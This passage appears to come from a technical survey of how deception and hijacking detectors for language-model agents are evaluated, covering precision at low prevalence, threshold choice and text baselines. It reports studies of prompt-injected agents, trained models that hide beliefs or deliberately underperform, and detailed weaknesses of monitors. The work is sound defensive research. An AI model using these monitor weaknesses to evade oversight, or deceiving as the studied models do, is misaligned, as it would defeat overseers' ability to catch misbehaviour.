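When AUROCs are this high, small differences between them can mean large differences in recall at a low false positive rate. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.97 would mean a recall of 63% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 33% at 0.1%. An AUROC of 0.99 would mean 83% and 58%. Real scores can be far from this pattern. If 1% of negatives outranked every positive and the ranking were otherwise perfect, the AUROC would be 0.99, but recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% would be zero. With the same AUROC and false positive rate, recall would be 99% if 99% of positives outranked every negative and the other 1% came last.

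The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of positive examples at a false positive rate of 1%. A probe with that AUROC would catch about 71% if its scores were normally distributed with equal variance in both classes.

Recall at a low false positive rate is harder to measure than AUROC, which uses every pair of positive and negative cases. In a test set with 1,000 honest replies, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single reply, so one unusual or mislabelled case can greatly change the measured recall while barely affecting AUROC.

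Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide differences in their false positive rates. Jälkö and colleagues report that privacy researchers have widely adopted the measure and often combine scores from many people's data to reach very low false positive rates. A single threshold then gives different false positive rates for different people, and the pooled rate is only an average. For a probe, if about a tenth of the negatives were coding questions, a pooled rate of 1% could mean 10% on coding questions and 0.1% on ordinary ones. Anthropic avoided this by calculating false positive rates separately for coding and general questions and plotting whichever results were worse.

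## How many alarms are false when the behaviour is rare?

When deception is rare, even a detector with a very low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. If 0.1% of 100,000 replies are deceptive, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive replies and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. So 999 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 91%, are false.

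The same steps lead to the precision formula given earlier. Out of N replies, the detector correctly flags π·TPR·N and wrongly flags (1 − π)·FPR·N. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels N:

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

For the detector above, this gives:

| Prevalence | Precision | Alarms per 1,000 replies | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.0% | 480 | 0.01 |
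| 10% | 91.3% | 104 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 49.0% | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 10.1 | 105 |

Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people ignore prevalence and judge an alarm only by how accurate the detector is.

### Why false alarms matter more than misses here

Dividing correct alarms by false alarms gives a simpler version of the formula:

correct alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

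The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 95 for this detector. More than half of the alarms are correct only if the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, which is 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%. Since the true positive rate can't exceed 1, this requires a false positive rate no higher than about the prevalence. Catching every deceptive reply instead of 95% of them would raise the precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

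*HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that look for faulty citations. If 2% of citations are faulty, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 9.3%, even though Gemini catches fewer of the faulty ones. These figures imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 5. *HALLMARK* notes that the tools rank in the same order by precision at every prevalence, which follows from the formula as long as the true and false positive rates don't change.

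*StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for AI agents that go rogue, using a test set in which 8.1% of cases are rogue. A pattern-matching monitor caught 86% of them but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases. Its precision was 8.9%, hardly better than the 8.1% expected from picking cases at random. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, for a precision of 60%. The 8.1% base rate is only the share in the test set, though *StepShield* calls it realistic. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the judge's precision would be 1.7%.

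### An audit of eleven evaluations

A published precision means little without the prevalence at which it was measured. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audited eleven works on detecting compromised or anomalous behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

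Eight of the eleven works used test sets that mix positive and negative cases. The positive share ranged from 16.5%, in one test of a detector called Skynet, to 86.3%, in one test of MCPShield. Successful hijacks are probably a far smaller share of real sessions than 16%. Of the other three works, one scored the two classes separately, one gave only qualitative results and one tested individual prompts. None of the eleven varied the share of attacks. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit relied on targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations.

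The researchers then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacked runs in the training data. From the results on a test set of 831 attacked runs and 825 harmless ones, they used the formula to calculate what the precision would be if 2% of runs were attacked. None of these detectors uses activations, but the arithmetic is the same for probes.

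| Detector | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judging each action | 0.856 | 0.769 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 185 |
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
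| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | 1.000 | 15 |

The logistic regression on behaviour and tools has a fairly high AUROC of 0.879, but at 2% prevalence it raises 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. With the same error rates, its precision would be 0.96 on a test set with 86.3% attacks and 0.44 on one with 16.5%, the highest and lowest shares in the audit. At 0.1% prevalence, its precision would be 0.004.

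The word-frequency classifier's perfect precision is misleading. Each category of run in AgentDrift came from its own template, so the classifier could rely on incidental words. The token "2026", for example, appears in 74% of benign training runs but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, the classifier's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Even on AgentDrift, zero false alarms among 825 harmless runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.4%, so precision could be as low as 0.77 if 2% of runs are attacked.

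### Which negatives?

Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless runs in the test set. The logistic regression on behaviour and tools flagged 38.7% of them, but only 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. At 2% prevalence, its precision would therefore be 0.076 with the actual mix, 0.117 if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives.

Precision depends less on the mix of negatives than on prevalence, although the researchers conclude that it depends equally on both. Going from only ordinary negatives to only hard ones divides precision by three, but lowering the prevalence from 10% to 1% divides it by eight, from 0.31 to 0.039. Real traffic is also unlikely to contain only ordinary or only hard negatives. Still, someone who reports only the prevalence could be wrong about precision by a large factor.

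Changing the benchmark can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also judged each action, using the same released prompt as Llama, and flagged a session if any action looked wrong. It flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo precision is uncertain (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591), partly because AgentDojo had only 392 harmless sessions.

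### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

Because AUPRC also depends on the prevalence of the test set, the audit's researchers used prevalence-weighted average precision instead. It keeps the true and false positive rates measured at each threshold, but uses the formula to recalculate precision for a chosen prevalence π:

average precision at π = Σₖ (TPRₖ − TPRₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ(π)

The sum runs from the highest threshold to the lowest, and weights the precision at each threshold in proportion to the positives that threshold adds. Siblini and colleagues did the same kind of recalculation for F1.

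In the earlier example with three deceptive and five honest replies, the false positive rates at the three deceptive replies were 0, 1/5 and 2/5. At a prevalence of 2%, the corresponding precisions are 1, 0.064 and 0.049. Their average is 0.37, compared with 0.76 at the test set's own prevalence. Nearly all of the 0.37 comes from the top-ranked reply. If we add one honest reply that scores higher than all the others, the average falls to 0.04. When the chosen prevalence is low, the measure depends heavily on the few highest-scoring negatives, which a small test set can't measure reliably.

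The older alternative is to discard positives until the test set has the desired prevalence. With 825 negatives and a target of 2%, that would leave about 17 of the 831 attacked runs. An earlier version of the study used this method, and the confidence interval for the logistic regression on behaviour and tools was 2.46 times as wide.

That detector's average precision fell from 0.523 at a prevalence of 10% to 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Random scores would have an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence. The detector's AUROC was 0.879 at all three prevalences, so it doesn't show the effect of rarity.

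Average precision doesn't show how a monitor will perform at the threshold its users choose. At a prevalence of 2%, the logistic regression on behaviour alone had a higher average precision than Llama (0.152 vs 0.089). But at the thresholds in the table, where the two caught similar shares of attacks, Llama had the higher precision (0.083 vs 0.054).

### The same F1 can hide very different precision

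*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can use the innocent-looking earlier steps of an agent's plan to predict that the plan will turn unethical. Its scenarios come in ethical and unethical pairs, so half the test cases are positive. The paper also recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8%, a figure taken from the share of chatbot users' queries that are malicious. It acknowledges that this share is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

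| Monitor | F1 on the even test set | Share of unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 0.445 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 0.896 |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table but the lowest precision when 8% of plans are unethical. Judging from its figures, it flags about 14% of ethical plans, which lowers its precision only a little when half of the plans are unethical. At 8%, about two thirds of its alarms are false, and at 1% about 94% would be.

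The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% prevalence. No monitor in the table meets both conditions overall, but Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct comes close and meets both on the academic and legal scenarios. The cutoffs are the paper's choice, and someone with a different tolerance for false alarms could reasonably pick others.

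*PreAct-Bench* also tested a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B and reported an average F1 of 0.774, but not the probe's precision at 8% prevalence. That precision can't be calculated from F1 alone. On an even test set, a probe gets an F1 of 0.774 if it catches 63% of unethical plans without any false alarms, or if it catches all of them but also flags 58% of ethical plans. At 8% prevalence, the precision would be 1 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. If a paper gives the true and false positive rates, readers can calculate the precision at any prevalence.

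### Carrying precision over to rarer cases

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measures how large an error people can make by treating precision as a fixed property of a detector. Its example is a program that scanned futures prices for sudden moves to find the times of economic announcements. Official records showed which detections were real.

They ran the program on three sets of dates. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, every candidate was a real announcement, so precision had to be 1. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of candidates were real announcements of job figures, and precision was 0.910. On the days when inflation figures might come out, only 10.5% of candidates were real, and precision was 0.183. Someone who averaged the precision from Fed meetings and first Fridays would expect 0.955 on the inflation dates, an overestimate of 422%.

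The formula gave 0.177, an error of 3.3%. Huang and colleagues used the prevalence and true positive rate from the inflation dates themselves, which makes the result less impressive as a forecast. Averaging the true positive rates from the other two sets instead would still give about 0.20, so knowing the prevalence matters most.

The program was also unusually bad, flagging about 36% of ordinary periods because of a mistake in its code. The Fed dates couldn't reveal this because they contained no negatives, and the first Fridays contained only 36 negatives. A much better detector can produce an even larger error if prevalence changes enough. The detector that catches 95% of positives and flags 1% of negatives has a precision of 99% on an even test set, more than 11 times its precision at a prevalence of 0.1%.

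### When is low precision acceptable?

At a precision of 9%, reviewers check about 11.5 alarms for each deceptive reply they find, which may be acceptable if finding one is worth more than the effort of 11.5 checks. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, make this argument about defences against callers who impersonate someone with AI-generated video or audio. More false alarms may be justified when an alarm leads to a call back before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. They also suggest checking only high-value decisions, which can raise the prevalence of impersonation among the cases checked and so improve precision.

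Another option is to send alarms to a second, more accurate classifier. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two classifiers' errors are independent within each class, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the second classifier confirms 90% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones. Of the 1,094 alarms in the opening example, it confirms about 86 correct ones and 50 false ones, which raises precision from 9% to 63%.

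The improvement depends on the classifiers making different mistakes. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 5% of the rest, about 524 false alarms remain and the precision is 14%. *Agentic Security* warns that such overlap is likely when both stages use models from the same family with different prompts. Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text may work better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that probes appeared to pick up information that separate fine-tuned classifiers missed.

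Their system at Anthropic shows how low precision can be in the first stage. It screens conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction, and a flag from the first stage triggers a closer check instead of a refusal. In one version, a small language model passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful, the small model's precision would have been at most 1%. Kramár and colleagues similarly have a language model check only the prompts for which Gemini's probe gives an uncertain score.

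In a later version, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe for the initial screening and a probe combined with a language model for the final decision. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 50 conversations in 100,000. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, at least 49 of those 50 flags would be false, and precision would be at most 2%. The system would still inconvenience very few users.

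Extra checking can't recover cases that never raised an alarm. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) uses a language model to check the findings of a website security scanner. It notes that the combination can't find more than the scanner alone, and can find less because the checker wrongly dismisses some correct alarms. In the two-classifier example, the share of deceptive replies caught falls from 95% to 85.5%.

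### Alarm volume and the cost of a miss

Anyone who defends a low precision on these grounds should also report how many alarms the monitor raises per thousand cases, since that determines the workload of checking them. This number is easier to predict than precision because, when positives are rare, it is close to 1,000 times the false positive rate. As prevalence rises from 0.01% to 1%, the alarms raised by the detector with rates of 95% and 1% increase from 10 to 19 per thousand replies, while its precision rises from 0.9% to 49%. Developers who don't know the prevalence can still estimate the workload, and can give precision for a range of plausible prevalences, as Ho and colleagues recommend.

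The number of alarms a monitor raises doesn't show how many cases it missed. OpenAI's monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, few enough for people to read even if nearly all were false. But SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. With tens of millions of runs, the unmonitored runs could outnumber the alerts.

The best detector can also depend on how harmful a miss is. At a prevalence of 2%, the audit's recurrent network raises 58 alarms per 1,000 sessions and misses about 6.4 of the 20 hijacked sessions. The logistic regression on behaviour and tools raises 203 alarms and misses about 4.6. The recurrent network therefore requires 145 fewer reviews but misses 1.8 more hijacks, or about one for every 80 reviews avoided. At these thresholds, the logistic regression is the better choice for anyone who considers a missed hijack worse than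 80 unnecessary reviews, even though its precision is only a third as high.

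## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does a 1% false positive rate count?

A false positive rate belongs to one threshold and one set of negative cases. Papers often report how many positives a probe catches "at 1% FPR", but researchers arrive at that 1% in different ways. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect negative cases that played no part in training the probe, such as replies to harmless chat prompts.
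2. Turn the probe's scores for the tokens of each reply into one score per reply.
3. Find the score that only 1% of these replies exceed (the 99th percentile) and make it the threshold.
4. Apply the threshold unchanged to the test data.

With 1,000 harmless replies, the threshold falls between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. With 200, it depends on the top two or three, so one odd reply can move it a lot. According to Gao, a researcher needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α) independent negatives to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most α, which is 59 for a rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. With fewer than 299, there is more than a 5% chance that the sample includes none of the highest-scoring 1% of all negatives, in which case even its highest score is too low a threshold for a 1% rate.

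That standard is stricter than taking a percentile. On one benchmark Gao had 100 independent negatives, and the threshold for a 5% false positive rate had to be the second-highest score among them. On another he had only 23, too few to set a threshold for either 5% or 10%, so he recorded that the monitor abstained.

### From token scores to a reply score

Averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but a longer harmless text has more tokens that could score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they chose thresholds for Gemini probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens flagged 0.5% of harmless long prompts but missed 99% of long attacks. A probe that added up the highest values from 20 scorers missed none of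 the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of harmless short ones. The probe they selected for further tests averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missed 3.0% of long attacks.

The threshold has to come from the same kind of score as the one it will be compared with. If the probe scores a reply by its average, the percentile must be taken over reply averages and not over single tokens. Here are two invented sets of 100 harmless replies:

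| | Noisy tokens | A few short replies |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | All replies have 100 tokens, of which 5 score 4 and 95 score 0 | 95 replies have 200 tokens scoring 1, and 5 replies have 10 tokens scoring 3 |
| 99th percentile of all tokens | 4 | 1 |
| 99th percentile of reply averages | 0.2 | 3 |
| Harmless replies above the token threshold | 0% | 5% |
| Deceptive reply averaging 2, token threshold | missed | caught |
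| Deceptive reply averaging 2, reply threshold | caught | missed |

In the set with noisy tokens, single tokens vary much more than averages do, so the token threshold is far too high. In the other set, the short replies make up 5% of the replies but only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, too few to affect the token percentile. The token threshold is therefore too low, and the probe seems to catch more deception at a 1% false positive rate than it really does.

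This mistake appears to have inflated a well-known result. Apollo Research had reported that its deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce the probe in *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code took the 99th percentile over individual token scores, pooled across the calibration replies, although the probe scored each reply by its average. They could match the published performance only by doing the same. When they took the percentile over reply averages, detection on the roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

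Since detection fell, the corrected threshold must be higher than the original. The 96% detection rate at the original threshold therefore came with false alarms on at least 1% of the harmless replies, and probably more. Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the threshold rose, and short replies are only one possible cause. They add that the Apollo researchers had warned that recall was unstable and that small changes, such as using another layer, made a large difference.

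### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The replication is an appendix to a larger study at the UK AI Security Institute. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector helps auditors alongside other tools, even if it picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% probability that the model believes it has some hidden goal.

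Testing the strong hope requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. Researchers often use "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known flaw. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have only learned to give that answer. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available organisms and found little evidence of real beliefs in most of them. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even before such training. When asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, it claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

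Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. When tested in unfamiliar situations, the models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other, and the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming in 94%.

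For comparison, they built a set of about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, called Varied Deception, in which prompts tell the model to be honest or give it a reason to lie. They ran four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters:

- The Apollo-style probe averages its score over the tokens of the reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied.
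- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and reply and rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

For all but the judge, the threshold was the score that flagged 1% of replies to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On the trained liars, every detector except the judge did much worse than on prompted lies from the same base models:

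| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. It had an advantage because it reads the reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

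The Apollo-style probe's failure may not be due to training. When Cooney and colleagues only instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the probe had a balanced accuracy of just 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. On the same test, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its lower scores on the trained versions probably come from the training. This comparison covers one behaviour in one model.

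### How balanced accuracy can be 0.52 when AUROC is 0.75

Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe, at this threshold, flags lies only four percentage points more often than honest replies. A probe that ranks lies above honest replies fairly well can still score this low if the threshold is so high that it flags almost nothing, or so low that it flags almost everything.

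A strict threshold alone can produce most of this gap. The blurry probe in the discussion of AUROC also has an AUROC of 0.75, but it catches only 8.5% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. If the threshold were slightly too strict for the new data and flagged only 0.4% of honest replies, balanced accuracy would be 0.52. The best possible threshold would give 0.68.

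So the 0.52 shows that a monitor using this threshold would be nearly useless against these lies, but it is poor evidence that the activations contain no information about them. The AUROC suggests that the activations contain some information, and that someone with labelled lies could find a more useful threshold. However, a balanced accuracy of 0.68 would still mean flagging about a third of honest replies.

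Two probes in the table have an AUROC of 0.75, so they rank the trained models' replies about equally well. The Did-You-Lie probe has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.65, because its threshold from Alpaca happens to suit the new data better. Someone who compared only balanced accuracy would conclude that the other probe had lost nearly all its signal.

Even the 0.75 may partly reflect the choice of questions. In the gender tests, the lies all answer questions about gender, while the honest answers are about things like the user's age or hair colour, so a probe could rank them partly by topic. Cooney and colleagues also caution that some replies labelled as lies may not be lies, and that nobody trained their models to evade detectors. They conclude that current detectors fall well short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

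### One per cent of which replies?

Alpaca prompts are tidy instructions that have little in common with an audit or real chat. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how a threshold set on such prompts performs on real ones. They trained linear probes to detect jailbreaks in prompts to four chat models. They set the threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set like Alpaca, and applied it to ToxicChat, which contains harmless prompts from real users. They then set new thresholds on separate ToxicChat prompts.

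| Model | ToxicChat prompts flagged, 5% Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, 5% Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, 5% ToxicChat threshold | Jailbreaks caught, 1% ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The Dolly threshold flagged two to four times as many real prompts as intended. Reporting its detection rates as "at 5% FPR" would overstate the probes' performance on real traffic by 20 to 36 percentage points. Using Dolly made the probes look especially good because their training negatives included other Dolly prompts. Chance may also have contributed, since with only 200 calibration prompts, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate could have an actual rate of about 9%.

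A small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the detection rate. Another detector in the same study compares a prompt's activations with stored examples. Raising its false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased its detection of one family of jailbreaks from 11% to 100%.

Moving between domains can have the same effect as moving between sources of chat. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a probe on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 domains, fitting it in one domain and applying it in another. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set to flag 5% in its own domain typically flagged 7% elsewhere, but it flagged more than 25% in the worst 5% of pairs.

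Unrelated chat is also a poor comparison if the setting alone reveals which answers are lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Because a probe could separate these answers by detecting only the role-play instruction, they also placed the assistant's true answers after that instruction, so that true and false answers shared a setting. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly in this version. If the instruction alone raises a probe's scores, a threshold set on ordinary chat will flag true and false answers alike.

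The false positive rate can be even higher on hard negatives, which here are legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used 70 pairs of requests that language models had written and he had reviewed by hand. Each pair had a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as adapting malware for an attack and analysing it after one. He set the thresholds from the positive class, at a score that 95% of harmful requests in another dataset exceeded. On the pairs, probes on five models flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged few prompts in XSTest, a more general set of harmless requests.

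New thresholds would not have solved this. The AUROC fell from above 0.99 on the original data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%.

The right negatives depend on the claim. To estimate how many alarms staff will have to read, the negatives should be a sample of real traffic, with hard cases in their natural proportion. To test whether a probe detects lying rather than the situations in which models lie, they should be honest replies from those situations. At a single threshold, the selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives, and a paper could report any of these as the probe's false positive rate.

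### One per cent of tokens, replies or tasks?

A rate of 1% per reply becomes a higher rate per task when an agent produces many replies in one task. If each of n harmless replies has a probability p of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms on different replies were independent, a false positive rate of p = 1% per reply would give a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten replies, and 18% with 20. At p = 5%, the chance would be 40% with ten replies. Replies within a task usually resemble one another, which tends to make the true chance lower, but Gao points out that without knowing how they are related, one can say only that it lies between p and n times p, where n is the number of replies.

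In his tests on AgentDojo, an agent attempted each task ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the monitor, so he set the thresholds on whole tasks. Thresholds meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of tasks gave them on 19% to 20%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt.

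### Weighing errors instead of fixing a rate

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold for Gemini that minimizes a weighted sum of the error rates on all validation datasets, rather than fixing a false positive rate. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives.

In practice only two of these weights affect the threshold, because the validation data contain ordinary short prompts and short attacks but no hard negatives. The rule then amounts to lowering the threshold for as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings in at least ten points of attacks. In the earlier worked example with two normal distributions, it compares with other rules as follows:

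| Rule for the threshold | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability above 0.5, balanced training data | 84% | 16% | 0.84 |
| False alarms weighted ten to one | 44% | 1.6% | 0.71 |
| 99th percentile of honest replies | 37% | 1.0% | 0.68 |

The weighted rule allows more false alarms when they increase detection enough, and its weights show how bad a miss is considered relative to a false alarm. But it requires examples of attacks, whereas a percentile requires only harmless cases, which are much easier to collect.

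The weights are a matter of judgement, and Kramár and colleagues revised theirs after seeing results. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but found that this led to too many misses. With that weight, the selected design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 17% of short attacks, compared with 0.7% and 9% under the revised weights. The threshold may not account for the whole difference, since the weights also determine which of 100 training runs the researchers keep.

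The validation data is deliberately unlike the test data. For example, none of the ordinary validation prompts involve coding, while all of the ordinary test prompts do. The test results therefore include any drop in performance from using the threshold on unfamiliar prompts. Results don't include this drop when the threshold is set and tested on similar data.

A fixed cutoff of 0.5 avoids choosing a threshold, but it assumes that the probe's probabilities are accurate and that false positives and false negatives matter equally. It also needs the prior correction when class shares change. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its probes' probabilities were mostly too low, so a cutoff of 0.5 would miss some cases that should be flagged. A cutoff tuned on one dataset may not work on another. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register,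 Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, a cutoff tuned on one style of question didn't carry over to others.

Some papers tune the threshold on the test data, which only appears to solve the problem. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) measured the effect of threshold choice for classifiers that diagnose pneumonia in children from medical images. Replacing the threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, more than switching model architectures did. Choosing the threshold on the test labels added another 0.083, which no real user could obtain.

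Tuning the threshold on the test data also raises the score of a probe that cannot tell lies from honest replies. If a probe gives random scores to 50 lies and 50 honest replies, and the researcher picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on those 100 replies, that accuracy will average about 0.56 instead of 0.50.

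## Which baselines show that a probe reads more than the text?

Beating a guesser shows only that a probe's scores depend on the replies, possibly on a trivial feature of them. If most of the deceptive replies in a dataset are about money and most of the honest ones aren't, a probe that detects talk of money will have a high AUROC, and so will a search for the word "bank". To check for this, researchers compare the probe with classifiers that don't use the model's activations.

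A model computes its activations from the text, so anyone with the same text and weights could reproduce them exactly. But activations can make information much easier to extract, and they can reflect facts about the model itself. For example, whether Llama knows the capital of Burkina Faso depends on Llama's weights, and someone who sees only the question can only judge how hard it looks. A text baseline is a classifier that gets the visible text but not the activations. It tests whether the probe outperforms that particular classifier, so the result depends on how good the classifier is.

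| Baseline | What a probe rules out by beating it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Class shares | The probe only exploits how common each class is | It uses any clue in the text |
| Shuffled labels | The score is luck | It uses any real pattern, including topic |
| Control task with random labels | The probe memorised words | It uses obvious features of the text |
| Word counts | Vocabulary alone is enough | It uses word order or meaning |
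| Sentence embeddings | The general meaning of the text is enough | A better reader would do as well |
| Topic or difficulty labels | The probe only recognises topics or hard questions | It uses the wording within a topic |
| Untrained model | Mixing the words together at random is enough | Training only made the text easier to use |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network produces to summarise a text. Word-count baselines usually use TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others.

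### Control tasks

A probe might learn its task from the training labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang test for this with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they give each distinct word a random tag and use the same tag wherever that word occurs, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

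Activations can help with random labels too, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. Its accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on a random task, since activations that identify a word make its random tag easy to look up.

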